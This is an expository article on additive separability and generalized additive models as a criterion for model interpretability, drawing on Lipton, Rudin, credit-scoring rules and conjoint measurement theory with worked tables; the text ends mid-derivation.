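# Decomposability and additive separability as a criterion for model interpretability

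## What it means for a function to split into one-variable terms

A predictive model is, mathematically, a function: it takes several measurements of a case, which practitioners call features, and returns a number such as a price, a risk score or a probability. Such a function is *additively separable* when it equals a constant plus a sum of terms that each depend on one feature alone. Statisticians have fitted models of this kind since at least the early 1980s. Many people in machine learning regard them as interpretable, because a reader can plot each term by itself and add up the heights of the curves to get the prediction. How much understanding that buys is a harder question, but the property itself is simple to state. With d features x1, ..., xd it reads:

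f(x) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fd(xd)

The constant b is the intercept. Each fj is a *shape function*, a curve (or, for a feature with a few categories, a short list of numbers) that gives the contribution of feature j at each of its values. In *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, Chen and Ye (2023) define the property more generally for two groups of features. A function f is separable if f(x) = g(xU) + h(xV), where every feature belongs to exactly one of the groups U and V. Features may combine in any way inside a group but not across groups. Splitting the groups further until each has one feature gives the formula above. This definition concerns only the form of the function, whereas decomposability, as the computer scientist Zachary Lipton defines it, is a broader requirement that every input, parameter and calculation of a model have an intuitive explanation.

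### Two small tables

Suppose a bank scores customers for a refinancing offer, so income and debt both raise the score. Each feature is either low or high. Here are two invented versions of the score.

| Income | Debt | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 10 | 10 |
| high | low | 30 | 30 |
| low | high | 20 | 20 |
| high | high | 40 | 60 |

In Table A, high income adds 20 points whether debt is low (from 10 to 30) or high (from 20 to 40). High debt adds 10 points at either income. Each entry in the table is therefore 10, plus 20 if income is high, plus 10 if debt is high. In the notation above, b = 10, f1 is 0 for low income and 20 for high, and f2 is 0 for low debt and 10 for high.

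Table B differs in one cell. A high income adds 20 points when debt is low and 40 when debt is high. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. No choice of b, f1 and f2 reproduces Table B. To match the first three cells, high income must add 20 points and high debt must add 10, which gives 40 in the last cell, but the table has 60. The formal test for an interaction is a more compact form of this comparison.

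By the same arithmetic, an additive model also makes predictions for combinations that nobody has observed, and these can be bad. Chen and Ye give an example from credit scoring, again with invented numbers. A borrower's probability of default is 0.3 after one payment more than 60 days late, 0.2 after one payment 30 to 59 days late, 0.4 after two of the long delays, and 0.35 after one delay of each kind. If the data include no borrowers with one of each, an additive model can match all the remaining probabilities exactly, but it predicts 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for such a borrower, which is worse than the 0.4 for two long delays. As Chen and Ye point out, the borrower could then improve the rating by leaving the shorter debt unpaid for another month, and nobody could detect this problem from the training data.

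### Four forms that are easy to confuse

The table below lists the relevant forms for two features. Its last column gives the change in the output when x1 moves from u to v.

| Form | Formula | Change when x1 goes from u to v |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 | w1·(v − u) |
| Additive | b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) | f1(v) − f1(u) |
| Additive with a pairwise term | b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2) | f1(v) − f1(u) + f12(v, x2) − f12(u, x2) |
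| Product | c·g1(x1)·g2(x2) | c·(g1(v) − g1(u))·g2(x2) |

In the first two rows x2 does not appear in the last column. That absence is the whole content of additivity.

A linear model is additive, with the straight line wj·xj as its shape function for feature j. The converse fails, since an additive model may bend as much as it likes in each feature. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, illustrate this with 10,000 artificial data points from the formula

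y = x1 + x2² + √x3 + log(x4) + exp(x5) + 2·sin(x6) + noise

An additive model can fit these data perfectly apart from the noise, and its six plots then show a line, a parabola, a root, a logarithm, an exponential and a wave. The same paper also fits an additive model to 1,030 measurements of the compressive strength of concrete. Strength depends almost linearly on the amount of cement, but its dependence on water and age is far from linear, and the paper warns that the slopes of a linear model would be misleading for those two variables. Additivity is therefore a much weaker restriction than linearity, because the terms being added can be curved.

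A *pairwise term* depends on two features jointly. Table B is Table A plus a pairwise term that adds 20 points when income and debt are both high and 0 otherwise. With only two features, this form excludes nothing, because f12 could hold any table. With three or more, it rules out effects that depend on three features at once. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, stop at pairs, arguing that higher-order terms need abstract visualisation tools. A pairwise term can be plotted as a heat map, as *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) suggests, with one feature along each axis and colour showing the contribution.

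The number of maps quickly becomes a problem, since ten features make 45 pairs and thirty make 435. Modellers therefore keep a few pairs and set the rest to zero. *BAM* (2026), a paper on models made of two-feature terms, notes this option and also criticizes pairwise functions with complicated shapes for making a model hard to grasp intuitively. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, also see a reason to include as few interaction terms as possible.

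Products are the functions most likely to be mistaken for additive ones, because they also consist of one-variable functions. Table B is a product in which the score starts at 10, triples for high income, and doubles for high debt. A textbook example is the Cobb-Douglas utility function from economics, u(x, y) = x^a·y^(1−a) with a between 0 and 1, which Chen and Ye use for another purpose. A reader can plot each factor of a product separately, and "triples the score" is arguably as clear as "adds 20 points". But the number of points that a high income adds depends on the debt, so the function does not meet the definition. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so whether a function counts as additive depends on the scale used for its output.

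### Link functions and generalized additive models

Probabilities raise a practical problem for sums. A sum of shape functions can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to let the terms add on some other scale and convert the total afterwards. The *link function* g is the fixed transformation that connects the two:

g(expected output) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd)

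A model of this form is a *generalized additive model* (GAM). When g leaves its input unchanged, the GAM is a plain additive model. Côté and Côté require g to be strictly monotonic (always rising or always falling), so that one can undo g and recover the prediction from the sum. In their insurance models, g is the logarithm, which keeps predicted claim counts and costs above zero.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the common choice is the *log-odds*, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 10 per cent has about −2.2, and 90 per cent has about +2.2. If a model's intercept is −2.2 and the shape functions' values for a case add up to 2.2, the total is 0 and the predicted probability is 50 per cent. The total can be any real number, and the probability will still lie between 0 and 1. Such a model is additively separable on the log-odds scale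 but, in general, not on the probability scale.

Writers use "link" in two ways when describing the same classification models. Lou and colleagues use it for the logistic function, while most statisticians use it for the log-odds and treat the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into probabilities, as its inverse.

### Why each term is known only up to a constant

Even when a model is exactly additive, its terms are not unique. Adding 5 to every value of f1 and subtracting 5 from every value of f2 changes no prediction. The height of a single curve is therefore meaningful only under a chosen convention, though differences in height along the curve are meaningful without one.

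The terms are unique except for constants that can be moved between them. If two sets of terms give the same f for every combination of feature values, then changing only x1 must change both sums by the same amount. Only f1 can produce that change, so the two versions of f1 differ by at most a constant. This argument requires every combination of values to be possible. When features move together in the data, quite different sets of curves may fit almost equally well, a problem statisticians call concurvity.

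The standard convention is *centring*, which shifts each shape function so that its average over the data is zero and adds the amount removed to the intercept. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) includes this condition in its definition of the additive model. Here is Table A under three conventions that give identical predictions. In each case, half the customers have high debt.

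| Convention | b | Income: low, high | Debt: low, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" counts as zero | 10 | 0, 20 | 0, 10 |
| Centred, half the customers have low income | 25 | −10, +10 | −5, +5 |
| Centred, three quarters have low income | 20 | −5, +15 | −5, +5 |

High income contributes 20, 10 or 15 points depending on the row, but in every row it contributes 20 points more than low income. A centred value is a comparison with the average customer in some dataset, so anyone who quotes one should be able to say which dataset it is.

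Centring also lets one delete a term without biasing the predictions, a property Côté and Côté call modularity. Dropping the debt term from the middle row leaves predictions of 15 for low income and 35 for high, which still average 25. Dropping it from the first row leaves 10 and 30, which average 20, because that debt term included 5 points of the overall level. With centred terms, the average stays exactly the same on the scale where the terms add, but it may shift a little after conversion through a curved link. GAM software routinely centres its curves. For linear models, Côté and Côté do it by hand, subtracting from each numerical feature its mean in the training data.

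Côté and Côté study how a pricing model changes when an insurer refits it on newer data, and they measure the change by the distance between the old and new shape functions. For a categorical feature, a linear model usually reports each category relative to a reference category, as in the first row above. If the reference changes between fits, the two sets of numbers are no longer comparable, even where the predictions agree. They therefore force both fits to use the same reference before measuring the distance.

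Pairwise terms bring a larger ambiguity, since f12 can absorb any one-variable function of either feature. Centring the one-variable terms does not cure that.

### From additive regression to the GAM

Statisticians first turned to sums because data are sparse in high-dimensional space, and interpretability was at first a side benefit. To estimate a curve in one variable without assuming its formula, one can average the outcomes of nearby data points, but in ten variables there are hardly any nearby points. *Projection Pursuit Regression* (Friedman and Stuetzle, 1980 preprint, published 1981) gives the example of data spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube. A neighbourhood that captures a tenth of the sample has to span about 80 per cent of the range of every variable, which is too wide for a useful local average. Additive modelling avoids this problem by replacing one function of p variables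 with p functions of one variable (Friedman and Silverman, 1989), each of which is easy to estimate.

Friedman and Stuetzle themselves wanted something more general than an additive model. They object that "standard additive models" cannot represent interactions, and their example is the product x1·x2. Their own method adds up one-variable functions of weighted combinations of the features, which copes with the product because

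x1·x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)²

Friedman and Stuetzle treat the additive model as the special case in which each function takes a single original feature, and note that it takes less computation and is often easier to interpret. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, credit the additive model to Friedman and Stuetzle's work, but their use of the word "standard" suggests that Friedman and Stuetzle considered it already widely known.

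Hastie and Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models in 1986. In the 1970s, Nelder and Wedderburn had brought ordinary regression, logistic regression and several other methods together as generalized linear models, in which a link function connects the expected outcome to a weighted sum of the features. Hastie and Tibshirani kept the link and replaced the weighted sum with a sum of smooth curves estimated from the data. For a yes-or-no outcome, the log-odds are then a sum of one-variable functions. They made the same replacement in the proportional hazards model, a standard tool for analyzing survival times in medicine. Until then, an analyst who suspected a curved relationship had to guess a transformation of the feature, such as a square or a logarithm, and try it. The new procedure estimated the curve automatically, without what they called "detective work".

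Machine learning researchers later revived pairwise terms. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) proposed adding a small number of selected pairs to a GAM, because GAMs without them were significantly less accurate than models free to use interactions. Their method, GA2M, builds the best GAM first and then looks for pairs worth adding. Three decades earlier, Friedman and Stuetzle had suggested a similar order, which was to fit the additive part first and then run the general method on what is left.

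## What the criterion demands and the reasons given for it

Interpretability was once a side benefit of additive models, but by 2012 Lou and colleagues were calling it one of the main reasons to use a GAM. But additive separability is a property of a formula, and one can check it without asking whether anybody understands the model. People who call an additive model interpretable are claiming more than that, and they have meant different things by it.

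In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that papers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. He divides the possible meanings into *transparency*, which means understanding how the model works and is what the case for additive models rests on, and *post-hoc explanation*, which means extracting useful information from a finished model without necessarily showing how it computes its answer. A post-hoc explanation might, for example, highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output.

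### Three levels of transparency

Lipton looks for transparency in the model as a whole, in its parts, and in the algorithm that trained it.

Lipton uses *simulatability* to describe the transparency of a model as a whole. A person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human cognition is limited enough that the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. He also notes that a large model may take little work to run, since a huge decision tree may need only a short path of comparisons for any one case. No family of models is simulatable as such, because a linear model with enough features can be harder to simulate than a compact neural network.

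*Decomposability* requires each part of a model to make intuitive sense. Lipton's examples include a decision tree node that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model, described as the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. Because the requirement covers inputs, a model with anonymous or heavily engineered features fails it, whatever the model does with those features.

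*Algorithmic transparency* concerns how a model is trained. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data, and Lipton points out that deep learning offers no such guarantee. Additive models do not automatically have this property. Lou and colleagues fitted some of their additive classifiers by backfitting, which re-estimates one curve at a time against what the other curves leave unexplained, and some runs diverged or never finished. Gradient boosting fitted models of the same form more reliably, so the fault lay with backfitting.

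### Reading one feature at a time

Lipton says that decomposability accords with "intelligibility" as Lou and colleagues describe it in their 2012 paper, but the two match only loosely. Lou and colleagues want users to be able to understand the contribution of each individual feature. They allow the relationship between a single feature and the outcome to be arbitrarily complex, but they exclude complex interactions between features, a restriction Lipton does not impose. They also leave out his condition that the inputs mean something to the reader, although the inputs in their worked examples are readable, such as quantities of cement and water, or how often an email contains the word "remove" or a dollar sign.

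Lou and colleagues also rate each family of models with plus signs for intelligibility and accuracy. Linear models get three for intelligibility and one for accuracy, additive models get two and two, and unrestricted models get one and three. Experiments on a dozen datasets support the accuracy ratings, but the researchers tested no users, so the intelligibility ratings are their own judgement. That judgement seems reasonable, and it reflects the fact that a curve is harder to read than a slope. A year later, when proposing to add pairwise terms, Lou and colleagues wrote that previous studies had shown users can interpret standard GAMs. Their 2012 experiments can't be evidence for that, because they measured only accuracy.

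The 2012 paper also limits the claim, stating that even linear models lose intelligibility when they have hundreds of terms. A reader could still look up the effect of any one feature in an additive model of that size, but few readers could say what the model as a whole does.

A more modest term fits this situation better. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call a model *modular* if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction-making process independently of the rest. GAMs are one of their examples. They also include neural networks built from separate modules, and probabilistic models in which some variables are conditionally independent of others. They consider modular models harder to understand than simulatable ones, or than sparse ones, which use few parameters. (This is broader than the property of centred terms that Côté and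 Côté call by the same name.)

| Property | What a person must be able to understand | Does additive form guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Every step from inputs to prediction | No, there may be too many terms |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Each input, parameter and calculation | No, an input or a curve may have no explanation |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | How training behaves | No, this depends on the fitting procedure |
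| Intelligibility (Lou and colleagues) | Each feature's contribution | Yes, if the terms are few enough |
| Modularity (Murdoch and colleagues) | Some meaningful part by itself | Yes, if the features mean something |

### Decomposable without being additive, and the reverse

Table B, the bank score with values 10, 30, 20 and 60, can be written as a decision tree that splits on whether income is high, then on whether debt is high, and ends in one of four scores. Each split is a simple test of a familiar quantity, so the tree is decomposable in Lipton's sense, and anyone can run it in their head. However, the scores can't be written as the sum of an income term and a debt term.

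One might suspect that this is a quirk of the scores, and that an additive model could at least make the same decisions. A real example rules that out. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents a three-rule model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules from Florida data:

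- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An additive score might sum one term each for age, sex and prior offences, and predict arrest when the total reaches a cut-off.

| Person | Prediction of the rules |
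|---|---|
| Man, 19, no prior offences | Arrest |
| Woman, 22, two prior offences | Arrest |
| Woman, 19, two prior offences | No arrest |
| Man, 22, no prior offences | No arrest |

The two people with a prediction of arrest have, between them, one man, one woman, the ages 19 and 22, no prior offences and two prior offences. The same is true of the two people with a prediction of no arrest, so an additive score must give both pairs the same combined total. To match the rules, both members of one pair would have to reach the cut-off and both members of the other fall short of it, which is impossible if the combined totals are equal. Changing the link function would not help, because a monotonic link only moves the cut-off. No additive model of these features can therefore reproduce these three rules, which a judge could memorize, even if its terms are nonlinear.

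An additive model can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a vendor sells a bank twenty columns of data named V1 to V20, each a weighted mixture of several hundred account records. The model b + f1(V1) + ... + f20(V20) is exactly additive, and the bank can plot all twenty curves, but a loan officer who learns that the score rises with V7 has learned nothing useful. Familiar inputs don't guarantee interpretability either. If the curve for age rises and falls a dozen times between 30 and 50, the model is still additive and the curve's horizontal axis is clear, but quite possibly nobody can explain the shape.

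### Reasons for preferring a sum

The reason closest to the definition is that a feature's contribution does not depend on the values of the other features. A reader can learn how much ten years at the same address contribute to the prediction and apply that to every applicant. Murdoch and colleagues point out that in models with interactions, a feature's importance can vary from one case to the next. But even in an additive model, a feature's contribution can depend on which other features the modeller included. Lipton notes that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can change sign when the modeller adds indicators of age.

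Seeing features separately is also not obviously desirable. Rudin recommends sparse models partly because they show how variables interact *jointly rather than individually*. If age changes what a prior offence signifies, a short list of rules can show that interaction, whereas a separate curve for each feature hides it.

A second advantage is size. With ten features that take ten values each, an additive model on its own scale needs 100 numbers plus an intercept, while an unrestricted table needs 10 billion entries, one for each combination of values. At one entry per second, a person could read the additive model in under two minutes, but the full table would take more than 300 years. The same argument supports many other models, though. A product of ten one-variable factors also needs about 100 numbers, Rudin's arrest model needs four lines, and even an additive model with all 45 pairwise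 terms has only about 4,600 entries.

The count is also a poor guide to what a reader can keep in mind. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and ten curves exceed that. The curves also don't directly show which kinds of applicant pass a cut-off, because many different combinations of contributions reach the same total.

Contributions also sum exactly to the score, on the scale where the terms add, so an itemized account of a prediction leaves nothing out, unlike the approximate explanations that people attach to more complex models. Each contribution is informative because it comes from a fixed curve, the same for everyone, so a reader who knows the curve can say how the contribution would change if the feature did. Exact summation alone would not be enough, since any model's prediction can be divided into ten equal parts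 that sum to the score without explaining it.

### Constraining, changing and supplementing one term

Additive form makes it easy to verify monotonicity, one of the constraints that Rudin thinks an interpretable model might obey. For example, a regulator might require that a credit score never rise with the number of late payments. If there are ten features with ten possible values each, checking an additive model means checking nine steps along the curve for late payments. Checking an unrestricted model means checking the same nine steps for each of the billion combinations of the other nine features' values, unless the model's design guarantees monotonicity.

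Some reasonable requirements involve several terms at once, though, and checking each curve separately will miss violations of them. In Chen and Ye's example of late payments, the additive model's predicted risk rose with each kind of delay, as it should, but the model still rated one long and one shorter delay as riskier than two long ones.

Editing one shape function likewise leaves every other contribution unchanged, so the immediate effect of the edit is predictable. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) treats the ability to edit a model as important in applications such as medicine, and Murdoch and colleagues describe how inspecting the separate terms of a pneumonia model exposed a dangerous error. But the algorithm estimated the other curves with the old term in place, so they may no longer be the best ones after the edit. Lou and colleagues suggest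 reshaping the remaining features after removing terms of low weight, which changes the rest of the model.

Additivity can also help users account for facts that the model leaves out. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to combine the two somehow. A transparent score would at least let the judge see the omission. If the score were additive, the judge could also ask how many points the missing fact should be worth. The answer would be right only if that fact neither interacts nor overlaps with the features already in the score. For example, a judge who adds points for a serious offence may be counting something twice if the score already reflects a long criminal record.

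### Scorecards and reasons for refusal

A scoring system is a linear model with few features and whole-number weights. Rudin traces such systems back to at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave parole candidates points for attributes such as being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Physicians have made hundreds of them by hand. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, searches for weights between −10 and 10 that fit the data well, and penalizes each feature it uses. One of its models uses five items, each worth plus or minus one point, to predict arrest within three years of release. A reader can do the whole calculation mentally, so this additive model is also simulatable.

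Lenders use a similar form. Lipton reports that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trained credit models by logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. The models' features included ranges of debt ratio and average account age, and each range had its own weight. Additivity also has a practical use for lenders, because US law requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit.

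The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, officially interprets this rule in its *Comment for 1002.9*. Under the comment as it stood in August 2026, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that used a scoring system may not omit any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant may not see, such as the age of a car. The lender can simply list "length of residence", for example, without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation as saying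 that it is not enough to tell applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average score on that factor and picks the largest shortfalls. The first uses the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100.

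| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 8 | 52 | 22 |
| Debt ratio | 20 | 32 | 12 | 36 | 16 |
| Age of accounts | 15 | 20 | 5 | 24 | 9 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 27 | 125 | 50 |

The shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between the applicant's total and the average total. They also avoid the ambiguity about constants, because moving points from one factor to another for everybody changes the applicant's score and the average equally on each factor. The applicant's largest shortfall still depends on the comparison group. It is the debt ratio when the group is applicants who just passed, and payment history when the group is all applicants. A lender that gives two reasons would name both either way.

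Interactions make the ranking less definite. In Table B, a customer with low income and low debt scores 10, which is 50 points below a customer who scores 60. High income alone would close 20 points of the gap, and high debt alone would close 10. The remaining 20 points appear only when both change. If the bank assigns them to income, income accounts for 40 points and debt for 10. If it assigns them to debt, debt accounts for 30 and income for 20. The rule does not forbid such a model, since the CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. But the bank needs a convention for dividing the shared points before it can name a main reason, whereas a purely additive scorecard has no shared points to divide.

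Applicants can try to manipulate a scorecard that anyone can read. Lipton's example is people who improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. Rudin replies that a score open to this kind of gaming was probably badly designed, and that improving one's score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. That seems right as an aim, but it is hard to find features that applicants can improve only by becoming more creditworthy.

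### Rudin's case and Lipton's doubt

Rudin wants people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use models that need no separate explanation. By "explanation" she means a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original, so an explanation of a model still in use must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, the user usually cannot tell whether a given case belongs to the other 10 per cent. Even when the two models agree, the imitation may reach its predictions from different features. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and Rudin argues that its reporters should not have concluded from this that COMPAS itself depends on race. An additive model avoids these problems because it calculates its predictions directly from its curves.

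This argument supports faithful models in general, of which additive models are only one kind. Rudin holds that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. She calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain, and she lists additivity as one possible constraint, along with monotonicity, causality and physical laws. Her best evidence for additive models comes from a 2018 competition in which FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on those data.

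When Lipton claims that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, he means that they are not better on every kind of transparency he distinguishes, so he contradicts the criterion less directly than he seems to. The claim applies to additive models as well, since linear models are additive. He grants that linear models have algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have too many features, and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something to a reader. In a study of clinical time series of his own that he cites, linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only with hand-engineered features, which made them less decomposable.

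Lipton is too generous to networks here. His own definition of decomposability also covers parameters and calculations, and readable inputs don't explain a network's thousands of weights. His example does show that a linear model can also lose decomposability before anyone fits it, a stage that people tend to overlook.

Rudin and Lipton differ mainly over preprocessing. Rudin says that, after preprocessing, simple classifiers often match complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. The team gained more from interpreting the results, correcting the data and building better features, and its most accurate models were sparse, with meaningful features.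 In Lipton's clinical example, however, the features that made a linear model competitive also made it hard to read. Both can be right about their own data. Whether an additive model deserves Rudin's confidence depends on its features, so one has to examine them before the curves.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that a search for an accurate interpretable model will often succeed. A finite dataset usually admits many models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls this set of models a Rashomon set. She suspects that if the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. Even if so, that model may be hard to find and need not be additive. Her own model for predicting arrests is a list of rules that no additive score can reproduce.

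## Fixing the output scale and the input variables

No additive score in age, sex and prior offences can reproduce Rudin's three arrest rules. But an analyst can define three new yes-or-no features: "man aged 18 to 20", "aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences", and "more than three prior offences". A score that adds one point for each feature and predicts arrest at a total of one or more agrees with the rules for every person. Changing the output scale can also make a non-additive model additive. A claim that a model is additive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale and the variables.

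### Interactions that a change of scale removes

The table below repeats Table B, the bank score with an interaction, and adds its natural logarithm and a new invented score, Table C.

| Income | Debt | Table B | Logarithm of Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 10 | 2.303 | 10 |
| high | low | 30 | 3.401 | 30 |
| low | high | 20 | 2.996 | 20 |
| high | high | 60 | 4.094 | 5 |

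Table B is a product, so it is exactly additive on the logarithmic scale. High income adds about 1.10 to the logarithm at either level of debt, and high debt adds about 0.69 at either level of income.

No increasing or decreasing transformation of the score makes Table C additive. High income raises the score from 10 to 30 when debt is low but cuts it from 20 to 5 when debt is high. Additivity would require t(30) − t(10) to equal t(5) − t(20), but an increasing transformation t preserves order, so the first difference is positive and the second is negative. A decreasing transformation swaps the signs, so the differences are still unequal.

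Psychologists have argued about this for decades, because they rarely measure the quantity they want to know about. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that response probabilities matter only to the extent that they reflect some underlying theoretical quantity, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, restate his distinction between *removable* interactions, which some monotonic transformation of the output eliminates, and those that no such transformation can eliminate. In a two-by-two table, every interaction is removable except those that cross over, meaning that one feature's effect changes direction depending on the other feature.

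Either feature's effect can change direction, so one has to check both. With scores of 10, 30, 20 and 25, in the same row order as above, high income always raises the score. But high debt raises it from 10 to 20 at low income and lowers it from 30 to 25 at high income, so the interaction is not removable. If neither effect changes direction, an additive scale always exists. For Table B, one could replace the scores 10, 20, 30 and 60 with 0, 1, 2 and 3, after which high income adds 2 and high debt adds 1. The same replacement would work if the last score were 31 or 6,000, so finding an additive scale for four numbers is weak evidence of anything.

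Wagenmakers and colleagues also add a class of interactions on the border between removable and nonremovable. Scores of 10, 30, 10 and 60 belong to it, since high debt has no effect at low income and adds 30 points at high income. No strictly increasing transformation can make a zero difference equal to a positive one. The interaction would be removable if the third score were 10.1 and would cross over if it were 9.9. When a model's predictions are this close to the border, the classification depends on differences that may be only noise from training.

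Their everyday example, which they credit to Loftus, is a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The initial speed and the increase combine additively if the output is final speed, but they interact if the output is travel time.

The same paper uses an invented memory experiment to show why this worries psychologists. People study a list of words once or five times, and the experimenter tests their recall after a short or a long delay. Recall falls by the same amount in both groups, so forgetting seems not to depend on how well people learned the list. But if an S-shaped curve connects recall to the amount of information in memory, the group that studied more has lost more information. With different recall figures, the same curve turns an interaction in recall into additive effects on information.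 Wagenmakers and colleagues drew on a questionnaire, citation records, textbooks and journal articles, and concluded that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the issue 33 years after Loftus wrote about it.

Someone judging a predictive model has an easier task than the psychologist, who has to guess at a hidden scale. The model's output is a known quantity, such as dollars or a probability of default, and the analyst can ask which scale its users need. A logarithmic scale is easy to defend for house prices because buyers understand "a garage adds 8 per cent". The scale that turns 10, 20, 30 and 60 into 0, 1, 2 and 3 is much harder to defend because, although it removes the interaction, the points it produces have no meaning outside the table.

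### When an additive scale exists

With more than four cells, a suitable scale may not exist even if there are no reversals. The general answer comes from *additive conjoint measurement*, a theory that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. The economist Gérard Debreu had proved a similar result in 1960 under different assumptions. Luce and Tukey asked whether an attribute such as loudness or preference can be measured numerically when we can observe only how combinations of two factors rank. For a model, the question is whether some sum u1(x1) + u2(x2) could produce the same ranking as its outputs. If so, an increasing transformation of the output will make the model additive.

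Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, list conditions that together are sufficient:

- *Weak ordering*: the combinations can be ranked consistently, with ties allowed. A model with a numerical output always meets this condition.
- *Independence*: if one value of a feature ranks above another at some value of the second feature, it does so at every value. Table C violates this condition.
- *The Thomsen condition*: if (a, r) ties with (c, q), and (c, p) ties with (b, r), then (a, p) ties with (b, q).
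- *Solvability*: a change in one feature can always be offset exactly by some value of the other.
- *The Archimedean condition*: no difference is infinitely larger than another, so enough equal steps will exceed any given difference.

Solvability in this form is often unrealistic, because there may be no amount of debt large enough to offset a very large income. Narens and Luce point out that a weaker version is enough. It requires an offsetting value to exist only when one candidate value makes the output too high and another makes it too low. Continuous models on a range of values satisfy this version.

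The Thomsen condition concerns ties, which are rare in tables. Its counterpart for inequalities is *double cancellation*. Take three levels of each feature and suppose the output is a sum on some scale. If (a, y) ranks at least as high as (b, x), and (b, z) at least as high as (c, y), then

u1(a) + u2(y) ≥ u1(b) + u2(x)

u1(b) + u2(z) ≥ u1(c) + u2(y)

If we add the two lines and cancel u1(b) and u2(y), which appear on both sides, we get u1(a) + u2(z) ≥ u1(c) + u2(x). So (a, z) must rank at least as high as (c, x). The following invented bank score breaks this rule.

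| | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Medium income | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| High income | 40 | 55 | 70 |

The score rises along every row and down every column, so no effect changes direction. Moving debt from low to medium raises the score more than moving income from low to medium, because 25 exceeds 20. Moving debt from medium to high also raises it more than moving income from medium to high, because 60 exceeds 55. On an additive scale, moving debt from low to high would therefore raise the score more than moving income from low to high. But the scores are 30 for debt and 40 for income, so income raises it more. No transformation of the score can remove the contradiction. Larger tables have longer versions of the same condition, which combine more inequalities.

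For a smooth function there is a shorter test. Suppose that t(f(x1, x2)) = u1(x1) + u2(x2). Differentiating with respect to each feature and dividing one result by the other eliminates t:

(∂f/∂x1) / (∂f/∂x2) = u1′(x1) / u2′(x2)

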